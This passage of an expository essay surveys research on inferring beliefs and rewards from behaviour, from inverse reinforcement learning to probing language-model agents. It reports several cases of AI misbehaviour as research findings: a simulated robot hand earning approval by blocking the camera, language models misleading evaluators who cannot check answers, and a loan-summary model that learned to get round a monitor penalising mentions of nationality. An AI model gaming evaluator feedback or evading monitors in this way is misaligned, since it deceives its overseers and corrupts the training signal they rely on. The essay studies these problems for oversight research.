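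This assumes we know which part of the procedure represents the chance of winning. In a program, we may be able to tell from the variable names, but in a brain we need a linking hypothesis like the one Pitkow's group uses for beliefs. We could also watch her play when she knows her opponent's cards, but to interpret her play we would again have to assume that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

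### Learning how people plan

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead of specifying it by hand. They assumed a demonstrator plans the same way in similar tasks, then tested two ways to avoid the impossibility result. In the first, the analyst knows the demonstrator's rewards in some tasks, learns the planner from those tasks, and uses it to infer the rewards in other tasks. In the second, the analyst knows no rewards but assumes the demonstrator is close to optimal. The analyst trains a neural network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together until they fit the demonstrator's behaviour.

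The tests used 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator in small mazes with seven rewarded or penalised squares. Some demonstrators planned optimally. Others looked only a few steps ahead, gave in to temptation, planned to avoid temptation, or were over- or underconfident about where a move would take them. Each of these six types came with and without softmax noise. The researchers gave each method 8,000 examples of behaviour, and the first method was also given the rewards for 7,000 of them. They then planned optimally for the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward this earned.

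| Demonstrator | Assume a perfect planner | Assume softmax noise | Learn the planner from known rewards | Learn both, starting near optimal | Learn both from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% | 3% |
| Optimal | 87% | 74% | 87% | 89% | 3% |
| Optimal, with noise | 9% | 91% | 91% | 91% | 3% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 71% | 82% | 87% | 3% |
| Overconfident, with noise | 7% | 84% | 79% | 86% | 3% |

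The last column comes closest to an experimental test of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Without a starting assumption about the planner, the method recovered practically nothing about the rewards, yet it predicted behaviour best. When the researchers moved the walls of the maze, it predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, while the other methods predicted between 60% and 64% when they used a neural network as the planner. An analyst who chose a method by its predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the one that recovered the least about the demonstrator's rewards.

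Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the planner helps, but that the gain is smaller than the loss from using a neural network that only approximates planning. For the optimal demonstrator without noise, replacing the network with an exact planning algorithm raised the score from 87% to 98%. The exact algorithm also scored 96% or more for four of the five biased demonstrators without noise, although it didn't model their biases. But it didn't allow for the noise in the other half of the tests, where its score for the optimal demonstrator fell to 9%. Averaged over all 12 demonstrators, it scored 72%, well below the learned planners. The conclusion that the loss exceeds the gain therefore applies to demonstrators who, unlike real people, rarely make random errors.

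Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, leave out the planner altogether. They collect many tasks, each with some recorded behaviour and some states whose rewards are known. One neural network summarises the behaviour as a list of numbers $\psi$, and a second takes $\psi$ and a state $s$ and predicts the reward there. Training minimises the average squared error,

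$$\big(g(s,\psi)-R(s)\big)^2,\qquad \psi=f(\text{behaviour}).$$

The behaviour can be clumsy, or even consist of gestures that don't achieve the goal. Nobody has to describe how it arises, but it must come from the same source in training and in use.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, and under standard assumptions, the method gives the best possible estimate from the observed behaviour. They report that it scored close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' benchmark. They also say that in simulated robot tasks it inferred rewards as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, however bad the demonstrations were. To learn to pick up and place an object, a robot needed an exceptionally accurate reward function.

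Even the method's best possible guess can be poor. Suppose that three-quarters of the tea drinkers in the training data are rational and a quarter are perverse. The method will predict that tea has a reward of $0.75\cdot1+0.25\cdot(-1)=0.5$ for each of them, which is wrong in every case. The method avoids the impossibility result because the reward labels supply information that behaviour lacks, but somebody has to know those labels. An experimenter can tell a participant to reach for a particular block and reasonably assume that she wants to reach it, but nobody can label what she wants from her career.

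### Which wrong models do no harm?

Every model of human choice is wrong somewhere, so analysts need to know which errors they can tolerate. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, Skalse and Abate (2022) showed that a wrong behaviour model almost always leads to a wrong reward function. But a reward function can be wrong in ways that don't matter. Skalse and Abate's "Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning" considers two standards for the inferred reward. The weaker standard requires it to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

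An analyst who assumes softmax choice attributes the highest value to whichever action the agent takes most often. He will therefore find the right optimal policies if and only if the agent takes optimal actions most often in every state. It doesn't matter how the agent distributes her remaining choices.

Suppose a diner values three cafés at 3, 2 and 0. She goes to the best one 60% of the time and to each of the others 20% of the time, perhaps because friends sometimes choose for her. The analyst infers that the best café is worth $\log(60/20)\approx1.1$ more than either of the others, which he takes to be equally good. His inferred reward meets the weaker standard because it identifies the best café, but it fails the stricter one because it doesn't show which of the other two she would prefer if that café closed.

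A wrong inverse temperature is harmless by either standard, because it only changes the units of the reward.

Skalse and Abate found that the usual behaviour models are not robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Suppose someone takes a prize worth 6 now over one worth 10 next month, because her monthly discount factor is 0.5 and the later prize is worth only 5 to her today. An analyst who assumes a factor of 0.9 concludes that the later prize is worth less than $6/0.9\approx6.7$ when she receives it. If he then plans for her using 0.9, he will choose the earlier prize, although at that factor the later one is actually worth 9 today.

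These results describe which models lead to an exactly correct answer. In "On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models" (2023), Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan studied how quickly the answer gets worse as the model becomes less accurate. They proved that a tiny bias in behaviour, chosen by an adversary, can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Schwarzer and colleagues note that this holds when the agent's actions are continuous.

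A simpler example with two actions shows how such a thing can happen. Suppose a commuter minds a soaking 100 times as much as carrying an umbrella, and the analyst watches her only when the forecast chance of rain is 90%. He assumes softmax choice with an inverse temperature of 5, so she should practically never leave the umbrella at home. In fact she forgets it once in 1,000 mornings. The softmax rule can explain this only if the soaking hardly matters to her, and the analyst's estimate of her loss $L$ is

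$$L=\frac{1}{0.9}\Big(1+\frac{\log 999}{5}\Big)\approx2.6.$$

If she forgot it only once in a million mornings, he would still estimate her loss at just 4.2. The same kind of error has little effect on the estimate when the forecast is 30%. Ada, who has a loss of 4, then takes her umbrella on 73% of days, and changing that by a whole percentage point would shift the estimate by only about 0.03. This is because at 30% her choices depend strongly on how much she minds a soaking, while at 90% they hardly depend on it.

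Hong, Bhatia and Dragan also proved that if the likelihood has a single, sufficiently sharp peak as a function of the reward, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of behaviour. Their experiments with simulated and human data supported this. Improving a model of human choice should therefore improve the inferred reward in such cases, but an analyst has to check that the recorded behaviour is informative. He can compare estimates from different situations, or add a small rate of slips to the model and see whether the inferred reward changes sharply.

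### When a known bias helps

A bias that the analyst understands can make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality would. Chan, Critch and Dragan illustrate this in *Human irrationality* (2021) with an agent that can go for one of two rewards but risks falling into a hole. A rational agent keeps away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so its behaviour doesn't reveal which reward is larger. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

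Suppose an agent can go for a reward of 1 or a reward of 4, with a 50% chance of falling on the way to either and a penalty of 10 for a fall. Going for the larger reward has an expected value of $0.5\cdot4-0.5\cdot10=-3$, so a rational agent stays where it is. An optimist who puts the chance of falling at 10% expects $0.9\cdot4-0.1\cdot10=2.6$ and goes for the larger reward. An analyst who knows about the optimism can infer which reward is larger and that it exceeds 1.1, but an analyst who assumes that the agent knows the true risk will wrongly conclude that it exceeds 10.

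Chan, Critch and Dragan found that treating a systematically biased person as rational but noisy can be so misleading that the analyst would do better to ignore her behaviour and keep his prior. A bias can therefore help the analyst only if he models it correctly.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare the system's outputs, and developers train a reward model to predict these judgements. They then train the system further to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The evaluators are the agents here, since their judgements are the behaviour from which the developers infer an objective. Those judgements depend on what the evaluators want and on what they think the system did.

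In a 2017 case, evaluators watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball, and they sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only between the ball and the camera. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting such feedback according to what the evaluator believed she saw. If the developer knows that she thought the hand had grasped the ball, her approval is evidence that she values grasping. A reward model that learns from the true state of the scene would instead reward putting the hand between the ball and the camera. Lang and Forré also cite experiments in which language models misled people who lacked the time or skill to check an answer.

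Their model describes everything a system does, called a trajectory $\xi$, by the strength of each feature $\omega$ that the evaluator cares about. Let $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ be the true strength, $R_\omega$ the weight she gives to that feature, and $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ the strength she believes is there after an observation $o$. The true value of the trajectory and the rating she gives are then

$$G(\xi)=\sum_\omega\lambda_\omega(\xi)R_\omega\qquad\text{and}\qquad G_O(o)=\sum_\omega\epsilon_\omega(o)R_\omega.$$

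The developer knows the ratings, the features, their true strengths and the evaluator's beliefs about those strengths, and has to find the weights the evaluator gives the features. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, the evaluator reviews computer code and can overlook a security flaw. In a smaller version of that example, she gives working code a weight of 4, simplicity 1 and a security flaw −5.

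| Piece of code | What is true of it | What she believes | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works | Works | 4 |
| B | Works, simple | Works, simple | 5 |
| C | Works, has a security flaw | Works | 4 |
| D | Works, has a security flaw | Works, has a security flaw | −1 |

Suppose she has rated only A, B and C. A developer who ignores her beliefs compares A with C and concludes that security flaws don't matter to her. A developer who models her beliefs knows that she didn't notice the flaw in C, so her ratings are consistent with any weight on security flaws. This is better than being confidently wrong, but a system trained on one of the rewards that fit her ratings might still learn to add flaws.

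With D added, the developer who models her beliefs gets the correct weight of −5, even though she still misjudges C. The developer who ignores them now has two contradictory ratings for code with the same true features, and a least-squares fit gives a weight of −2.5.

Lang and Forré describe exactly what remains open in general. Take any change $R'$ to the weights that leaves every rating the same, so that $\sum_\omega\epsilon_\omega(o)R'_\omega=0$ for every observation. The ambiguity consists of all the changes $\sum_\omega\lambda_\omega(\xi)R'_\omega$ that such an $R'$ makes to the true values of trajectories. It vanishes if the true features of every possible trajectory are a weighted sum of the features she believed in on various occasions:

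$$\lambda(\xi)=\sum_o Z_{\xi o}\,\epsilon(o).$$

The developer can then calculate the true value of any trajectory by multiplying her ratings by the same coefficients $Z_{\xi o}$ and adding the results. For example, the true features of C are the ones she saw in D, so the true value of C is her rating of D, which is −1. The condition is also necessary if the developer can't rule out any weights in advance.

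The evaluator must sometimes believe she has found each kind of flaw that can occur, but she doesn't have to understand everything. Even a false alarm is enough if the developer knows about it, because the evaluator's rating would still show how much she dislikes that flaw.

Knowing something about the evaluator's objective can replace some of the ratings. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a child rates stories that differ in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. The developer can work out the weight the child gives each feature from the ratings of four suitable stories, or three if the developer already knows that the weights for scariness and moral lessons are equal and opposite. In a further example, a robot hand should press a button on a two-by-two grid, but the evaluator sees the grid only from below. She can't distinguish some positions from their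 mirror images, so a reward that favours one and penalises the other would leave her feedback unchanged. That ambiguity disappears if the developer knows that she doesn't care which way round the scene is.

The theory assumes exact ratings, and its guarantee doesn't cover the effect of noise on the result. If she noticed the flaw in D so faintly that $\epsilon$ was 0.1, her rating would be 3.5 instead of 4. An error of 0.2 in that rating would change the inferred weight of the flaw by 2.

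Knowing her beliefs is a bigger problem, since the developer has to know that she missed the flaw in C. Lang and Forré relax this requirement. The developer may use a different model of her beliefs if, for every set of weights she might have, the model contains weights that give the same true values and the same ratings. For example, the model may distinguish several kinds of security flaw that she does not. If this larger model leaves no ambiguity, it leads to the correct values. But a model with more features usually requires more varied ratings.

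Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from a large AI model, whose internal activity would supply the features. A second version of the AI model would have to represent the evaluator's mistaken view of each observation. The developer might get it by prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, by training it further, or by using a less capable version from earlier in its training. Lang and Forré call this proposal preliminary and report no experiments. They acknowledge that a model can imitate a person's mistaken answers while its internal activity still reflects the truth. The developer would then attribute to the evaluator knowledge she doesn't have.

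The proposal is simplest when the evaluator misses things only because they are out of view, and a more capable observer with the same view would miss them too. The developer can then train the reward model on exactly what the evaluator saw and apply it to the complete record. With the robot hand, the reward model would learn from the same ambiguous video the evaluator watched, then score new attempts using views that show whether the hand has closed around the ball.

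## Can the beliefs and aims of language models be inferred from what they do?

A developer can assume a good deal about what a human evaluator wants, but an analyst can assume much less about what an AI system wants. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two often lets us work out the third. An animal's desires are usually clear, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations. If a hungry dog walks past a bowl of food, it probably hasn't noticed it. But researchers disagree about what drives a language model has, or whether it has any, so the analyst has to infer both its beliefs and its goals from its actions.

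A language model's actions are hard to interpret too. A woman who says that a safe is empty and then tries to crack it has shown that she doesn't believe what she said. A chatbot only produces text, so when it contradicts itself, there is no separate action to show which statement it believes. Its beliefs also change easily with the wording of the prompt, and it readily plays a role when given a described situation. An analyst who alters the scenario therefore can't be sure whether he has changed what the model believes or which character it is playing. Smith and colleagues suggest studying software agents, which have more opportunities to act in ways that contradict what they say.

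Even then, an action may not show whether the model had a plan. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, developers trained a language model to summarise loan applications. They rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It may have been trying to fool the monitor, or training may only have given it a habit of harsher wording. The summaries fit either explanation, but Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the training task was so narrow.

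### Is a belief whatever predicts behaviour?

In "What does ChatGPT want?" (2025), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman summarise interpretationism, which holds that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Davidson held a similar view about people.

One doubt is that several attributions may predict an agent's behaviour equally well. Smith and colleagues, who take a similar view, give the example of someone who arrives at work and says that she left her keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether she believes it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. They think this limits how precisely we can describe a belief, but doesn't make beliefs meaningless.

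Some philosophers raise a deeper objection, that a belief requires an internal structure representing what the agent believes. An enormous table that stored a language model's answer to every possible input would give the same answers as the model, so an interpretationist who looked only at behaviour would have to credit the table with the same beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider both internal representations and dispositions to act, and argue that language models meet key conditions of several theories of representation.

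An analyst can test how well beliefs predict behaviour without settling this dispute.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine language models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a survey experiment produced the higher average response. Smolin and Wilder asked 16 questions about each case. One asked for a numerical probability, two for a rating on a five-step scale, and 13 for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

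They then tried to explain all 16 answers with a single hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, the language model's degree of belief in that case. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, with 1 for yes, they assume

$$\log\frac{P(a_j=1\mid z)}{P(a_j=0\mid z)}=\alpha_j+\beta_j\log\frac{z}{1-z},\qquad \beta_j>0.$$

The stated probability is drawn from a beta distribution, which ranges from 0 to 1, with mean $z$. This ties the hidden scale to ordinary probabilities. Given $z$, the 16 answers are independent, so $z$ must account for everything they have in common.

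The ratio $\alpha_j/\beta_j$ sets the belief at which yes and no are equally likely, and $\beta_j$ sets how sharply the choice changes there. With $\alpha_j=2.77$ and $\beta_j=2$, yes and no are equally likely at a belief of 20%. A language model with these values recommends screening 75% of the time at a belief of 30%, and 16% of the time at a belief of 10%. If both values were four times as large, the 20% threshold would stay the same, but the model would recommend screening 99% of the time at a belief of 30% and almost never at 10%. Smolin and Wilder found weak and noisy slopes for the less capable language models, while the strong ones came close to acting on a fixed threshold.

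To test the fit, they estimated these values on some cases and used them to predict answers in others. For each new case, they inferred $z$ from the answers to the three probability questions and predicted the 13 decisions. They also inferred $z$ from the decisions and predicted the probability answers. They measured accuracy by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would give 0.5. For the most capable language models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60 to 90% of the variance in their answers. Concordance was much lower for less capable models.

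Predictions for the best language models also stayed accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the equation to two domains and tested it on the third, or fitted it to some wordings of the decision and tested it on others. Giving each case a second hidden number made almost no difference, so one degree of belief per case captured about as much as this type of statistical model could.

These results are good evidence of coherence, but they concern belief much more than desire. Twelve of the 13 decisions came with a threshold or with payoffs, so the language model was mostly applying an objective it had been given. The prompts also told it to reason before answering, so a capable model could write down a probability, compare it with the threshold in the prompt and answer accordingly. A spreadsheet with a formula for kidney disease could pass much of this test, and few people would say it has beliefs.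 Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs.

The one decision without payoffs gives slightly more evidence about aims. If a language model recommended screening only when it put the chance that a patient was sick at 10% or more, it would be acting as if missing a sick patient were nine times as bad as screening a healthy one. This might still not be a stable preference, since the model could be repeating medical guidelines from its training data.

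### How much a stated probability reveals

Asking 16 questions about every case is laborious, so Smolin and Wilder checked how much predictive accuracy above chance they could keep by asking only for a numerical probability. For the best language models, this one answer gave over 90% of the above-chance accuracy they got by using all the other answers. It was a much poorer summary for weak models.

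But a good summary needn't be on the right scale. The 12 decisions with payoffs or thresholds came in matched sets of three. For example, a model might be told to screen a patient if the chance of disease is at least 20%, told that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one, or offered a bet that wins 4 points if the patient is sick and loses 1 if not. An agent that maximises its expected score should switch at 20% in all three. GPT-5.6 Terra came close to the instructed thresholds, with little difference between the wordings. Weaker language models departed from them and often accepted a bet only at a higher probability.

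A threshold in the wrong place is ambiguous in the same way as Mr Smith's bets. Suppose a language model correctly switches at a belief of 20%, but always states odds twice as high as those it acts on. At the switch it would state odds of one to two, or 33%, and the analyst would infer a threshold of 33%. An honest language model that ignored the instruction and waited until its belief reached 33% would give the same answers. Comparing the bets with the other two wordings helps, because exaggerated reports would shift the threshold equally for all three. If the threshold shifts only for the bets, the cause must lie in how the language model treats bets. Smolin and Wilder note that aversion to risk could make such a shift reasonable.

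### Which run has the belief?

Language models generate their reasoning partly at random, so two runs on the same case can produce different reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases in each domain, five times per case. They then continued each piece of reasoning five times, asking for a probability each time. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

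In a further test, they predicted a language model's answers from other answers that followed either the same piece of reasoning or a different one about the same case. Answers that followed different reasoning still helped, but those that followed the same reasoning were generally better predictors, sometimes substantially. Some of what a language model "believes" therefore comes from training and is common to all runs, while some exists only within one run. An analyst who pools the runs and fits a single belief to each case will mistake differences in belief between runs for decision noise.

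### Knowing more than it says

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, developed two tests of stated beliefs that require no assumption about what the agent wants. The stated probability should contain everything the agent knows that matters for its decision. Take all the patients to whom a language model gives a 20% chance of disease. If 30% of those it decides to treat turn out to be ill, and only 10% of those it doesn't, then its decisions contain information missing from its stated probability. An agent that really gave each of these patients a 20% chance would have no way to pick out the sick ones. In symbols, with $a$ the action, $\theta$ the true state and $P_E$ the stated probability, the test requires

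$$a\perp\theta\mid P_E,$$

which means that once we know the stated probability, the action tells us nothing more about the state.

The stated probability should also guide the agent's actions. Let $q_a(p)$ be how often the agent takes action $a$ when it states a probability $p$ that the patient is ill, and let $d_a$ be how much better the action is for a sick patient than for a healthy one. Then

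$$\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a$$

must not fall as $p$ rises. With two actions, this only requires that the agent treats more patients, and never fewer, as its stated probability increases. With three, it may order more tests at 50% than at 10% and fewer again at 90%, provided that it moves towards treatment. The analyst doesn't know $d_a$, so he checks whether any values would satisfy the condition.

Both tests allow for an agent that chooses with softmax noise or weighs its payoff against staying close to a default behaviour. Both also require that the agent's utility depend only on the action and the true state, not on the patient's description. Otherwise a reward for making exactly the observed decisions would fit any agent, with or without beliefs. Neither test is enough alone. For example, an agent that states random probabilities and acts at random passes the first, because its actions reveal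 nothing about anyone's health.

Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to diagnosis in four medical settings. They asked language models for a probability and a decision in separate conversations so that one answer couldn't influence the other. The models' decisions contained information missing from their stated probabilities, though the difference was small for the strongest models.

Random variation between runs can produce the same result even if the language model conceals nothing. Suppose half of the patients have a 10% chance of disease and half a 30% chance, and the model treats only the second group. If it sometimes reasons carelessly when asked for a number and says 20% for either kind of patient, then among patients with a stated probability of 20%, the treated ones will be ill three times as often as the untreated ones. The analyst could check for this by asking for the probability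 many times and averaging the answers. Smolin and Wilder did something similar when they replaced the single stated probability with the belief inferred from all 16 answers. For highly capable language models, the decisions then contained very little extra information about the truth, below 5% on their relative measure.

### Reading beliefs from inside the network

An analyst who can inspect a language model's internal workings need not rely on its statements. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to read an agent's beliefs from its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. They inferred its values separately, from its actions. Their agent, the language model gpt-oss-20b, moved through a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a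 goal. The researchers recorded 200 attempts, with 3,194 decisions in total.

The probes estimate where the agent is, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. Together these estimates give a probability $q(s)$ for each state $s$, which the researchers treat as the agent's belief. To infer its values, they assume the agent looks one step ahead and follows the softmax rule. The value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, written $g(s,a)$, is the value of the state it leads to. They calculate this value as a weighted sum of the activations associated with that state, and choose the weights that best fit the agent's actions.

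They then calculate the agent's expected regret, which is how much value it loses compared with someone who knows the state and always takes the best action. With averages taken over the belief $q$, the regret of action $a$ splits into two parts:

$$R=\max_{a'}E_q[g(s,a')]-E_q[g(s,a)],\qquad I=E_q\big[\max_{a'}g(s,a')\big]-\max_{a'}E_q[g(s,a')].$$

$R$ is the belief-action gap, the loss from the agent not taking the action that is best given its belief. $I$ is the value of missing information, the loss that remains even if the agent takes that action.

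Suppose an agent believes there is a 70% chance it is in one corridor and a 30% chance it is in another. Going left is worth 2 in the first corridor and nothing in the second, while going right is worth nothing in the first and 3 in the second. Left has an expected value of 1.4 and right 0.9, and an agent that knew its corridor would expect $0.7\cdot2+0.3\cdot3=2.3$. If the agent goes right, its expected regret is 1.4. The belief-action gap accounts for 0.5 of this, because left was the better choice given the agent's beliefs, and the value of knowing its corridor accounts for the other 0.9.

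Okcu and colleagues measured these quantities both when they forced the language model to answer immediately and after it had reasoned. Each cell in the table gives the figure from before reasoning, followed by the figure from after.

| Average over decisions | All 3,194 decisions | 2,465 decisions where every probe was right | 762 decisions in states new to the probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 / 0.582 | 0.676 / 0.554 | 0.700 / 0.670 |
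| Belief-action gap | 0.467 / 0.268 | 0.514 / 0.288 | 0.316 / 0.199 |
| Value of missing information | 0.214 / 0.314 | 0.163 / 0.266 | 0.384 / 0.472 |
| Spread of the belief (entropy) | 1.494 / 2.085 | 1.106 / 1.811 | 2.788 / 3.020 |

After reasoning, the actions matched the decoded beliefs more closely, even though those beliefs had become vaguer. The researchers conclude that some failures come from how the agent turns information into action, not from a lack of information.

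### How far to trust the gap

The weakest part of this calculation is the estimate of what the agent wants. On states left out of the fit, the inferred values predicted 45.2% of the actions after reasoning and only 29.2% before it. Guessing at random among the four actions would get 25%. Before reasoning, the agent also heavily favoured some directions, so always predicting its most frequent choice might have done better than 29.2%.

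If the values are wrong, a sensible action can look like a failure to act on belief. The researchers also fitted separate values before and after reasoning, so the gap could have shrunk partly because the second set described the agent better. The two sets may also be in different units, since the softmax rule measures value relative to noise. Dividing the gap by the total regret removes that problem, and the gap's share still falls, from 69% to 46% over all decisions. A change of units is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but dividing doesn't correct for wrong values.

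In a control experiment in a different maze, the researchers fitted values to the moves of a perfect planner instead of the agent's own, and accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. This suggests that the activations contained the information needed to rank good moves, and that accuracy was lower for the agent because its behaviour was harder to describe with one-step values. In another analysis, the action that the agent favoured at various points in its reasoning was on a shortest route 76.7% of the time. I suspect that assuming the agent wanted to reach the goal would have predicted its moves better than the values inferred from them.

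The decoded beliefs should also be treated with caution. The whole grid was in the prompt, so the agent had no hidden state to be uncertain about. The probes identified the agent's exact position in 34.8% of new cases before reasoning and 13.1% after. This drop could mean that the agent lost track of where it was, or only that the activations just before its answer contained less information about position. When the researchers asked the language model in 15 states whether each neighbouring cell was blocked, it was right every time. The probes were right between 73 and 100% of the time, depending on the direction, so they probably missed some information that the model had.

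Three of the agent's decisions support the researchers' conclusion without relying on the inferred values. Each time, the agent walked into a wall, even though the language model correctly identified the way as blocked when the researchers asked about it separately. But there are only three cases, and a separate question may bring out information that the agent didn't use when it chose its move.

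Okcu and colleagues also tested what controlled the action. When they combined one decision's prompt with reasoning from another, the agent gave the action that went with the borrowed reasoning an average probability of 60 to 67%, and its original action 13 to 17%. Pushing the activations towards a chosen action produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push of the same size. They had chosen activations that predicted well how decided the agent was, so being able to read something from part of a network doesn't mean that changing it there will change behaviour. Likewise, changing the neurons from which a monkey's belief was decoded may not change what the monkey does.

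### Motives that the experimenter assigned

The values inferred for gpt-oss-20b can't be checked directly, because nobody knows its true aims in the grid. Starace and Soule (2026), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, avoided this problem by assigning the motives themselves. They told the language model Llama 3.1-8B to play characters in a grid world, each with one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine "belief systems". They then trained neural networks to identify both from records of about 10,000 games.

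The networks identified the motivation 98 to 100% of the time, but the best of them identified the belief system only 34.0% of the time, where guessing would get 11%. They recovered 97% of the available information about motivations and 16.3% of that about belief systems. Accuracy ranged from 59.4% for the most recognisable belief system to 23.2% for the least. Characters who acted greedily or cruelly were easier to identify, because a character who helps a stranger might do so out of kindness, duty or calculation.

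These results do not show that aims are easy to infer and beliefs hard, because the "belief systems" are the nine moral alignments of the game Dungeons & Dragons, such as "lawful good" and "chaotic evil". Alignments describe what a character values, not what it thinks is true, so in the terms used for Greta and the commuters, alignments and motivations both belong to the objective. The motivations were also close to descriptions of behaviour. A character that wants speed takes few actions, and one that wants wealth picks things up. The networks' input even included questions the characters asked, such as what a sceptre was worth.

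The moral labels are also artificial because Starace and Soule kept only games in which the character's choices matched its profile well enough on a scoring scheme written for the experiment. In one example, a chaotic evil character who learns that a warden is abusing prisoners reports him to the authorities, and this scores 0.9 out of 1 for consistency with the profile. Starace and Soule suspect that Llama's safety training made its villains milder. If the label doesn't describe how the character behaves, no method could recover it from behaviour.

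The same networks did less well when three other language models played the characters, identifying motivations only 59 to 64% of the time and moral alignments 11 to 22%. A blind judge found these performances about as coherent and faithful to the profiles as Llama 3.1-8B's, so the networks had partly learned how that model plays a character. A language model told to play a miser may also have no wish for wealth outside the game, which is the difficulty with role-play that Smith and colleagues describe.

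### Predicting an agent somewhere new

Developers want to know what a language model will do in untested situations. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much an analyst could predict in the best case. They assume that the agent acts on an internal model of causes and effects and always takes the action with the highest expected utility. They also assume that the analyst can observe that utility and that the agent has correct beliefs about the effects of its actions in its training environment. These assumptions remove most of the problems described above, but the agent's behaviour in a new environment may still be impossible to predict.

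In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, to help as many patients as possible recover. In training, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. Among these, treatment 1 cures everyone and treatment 0 cures half. The system then moves to a clinic where a second drug has brought every patient to that blood pressure. Which treatment will it think is better?

For the 40% who would have had that blood pressure anyway, the system's beliefs match the record. For the other 60%, neither the system nor the analyst has seen what happens once the drug has changed their blood pressure, so the system may believe anything about them. At one extreme, it believes that treatment 1 would cure none of them and treatment 0 all of them, so it expects treatment 1 to cure 40% of patients overall and treatment 0 to cure $20\%+60\%=80\%$. At the other extreme, it expects treatment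 1 to cure 100% of patients and treatment 0 to cure 20%. The system's estimate of treatment 1's advantage could therefore be anywhere between −0.4 and 0.8, and the analyst can't rule out either choice.

Let $z$ be the new blood pressure, $Y=1$ a recovery, and $P_0$ and $P_1$ the probabilities observed in training under each treatment. The lower bound is

$$P_1(z,Y{=}1)-\big[P_0(z,Y{=}1)+1-P_0(z)\big]=0.4-[0.2+0.6]=-0.4.$$

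Bellot and colleagues prove that no better bound is possible from this data. Whenever the bounds leave both choices open, there are two internal models that fit all the observed behaviour but lead to different choices. The prediction improves if the new situation was common in training. If 80% of patients in training had had that blood pressure, with the same cure rates, the system would expect treatment 1 to cure at least 80% and treatment 0 at most 60%. The analyst could then be sure the system would choose treatment 1. Training in several environments also narrows the bounds.

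If the system knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not how, the analyst can't rule anything out, no matter how long he has watched it. This is consistent with the accurate predictions Smolin and Wilder made in new domains, because the bounds allow for every internal model that fits the data, including very strange ones, whereas Smolin and Wilder tested nine particular language models on questions that had the same form and mostly came with payoffs. Their results suggest that real language models are often more regular than the worst case, but they don't guarantee that a model will be in the next situation.

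Bellot and colleagues also allow the system's beliefs about the training environment to be slightly wrong. If the error is at most 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, the range widens to between −0.55 and 0.88.

They then suppose that the system has learned to pursue its own idea of health instead of actual recovery. If this idea agrees with at least 90% of actual recoveries, whatever the treatment and blood pressure, the advantage of treatment 1 lies between −0.64 and 0.82. If the analyst doesn't know how this idea relates to actual recovery, the advantage can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so the observed behaviour doesn't narrow the prediction.
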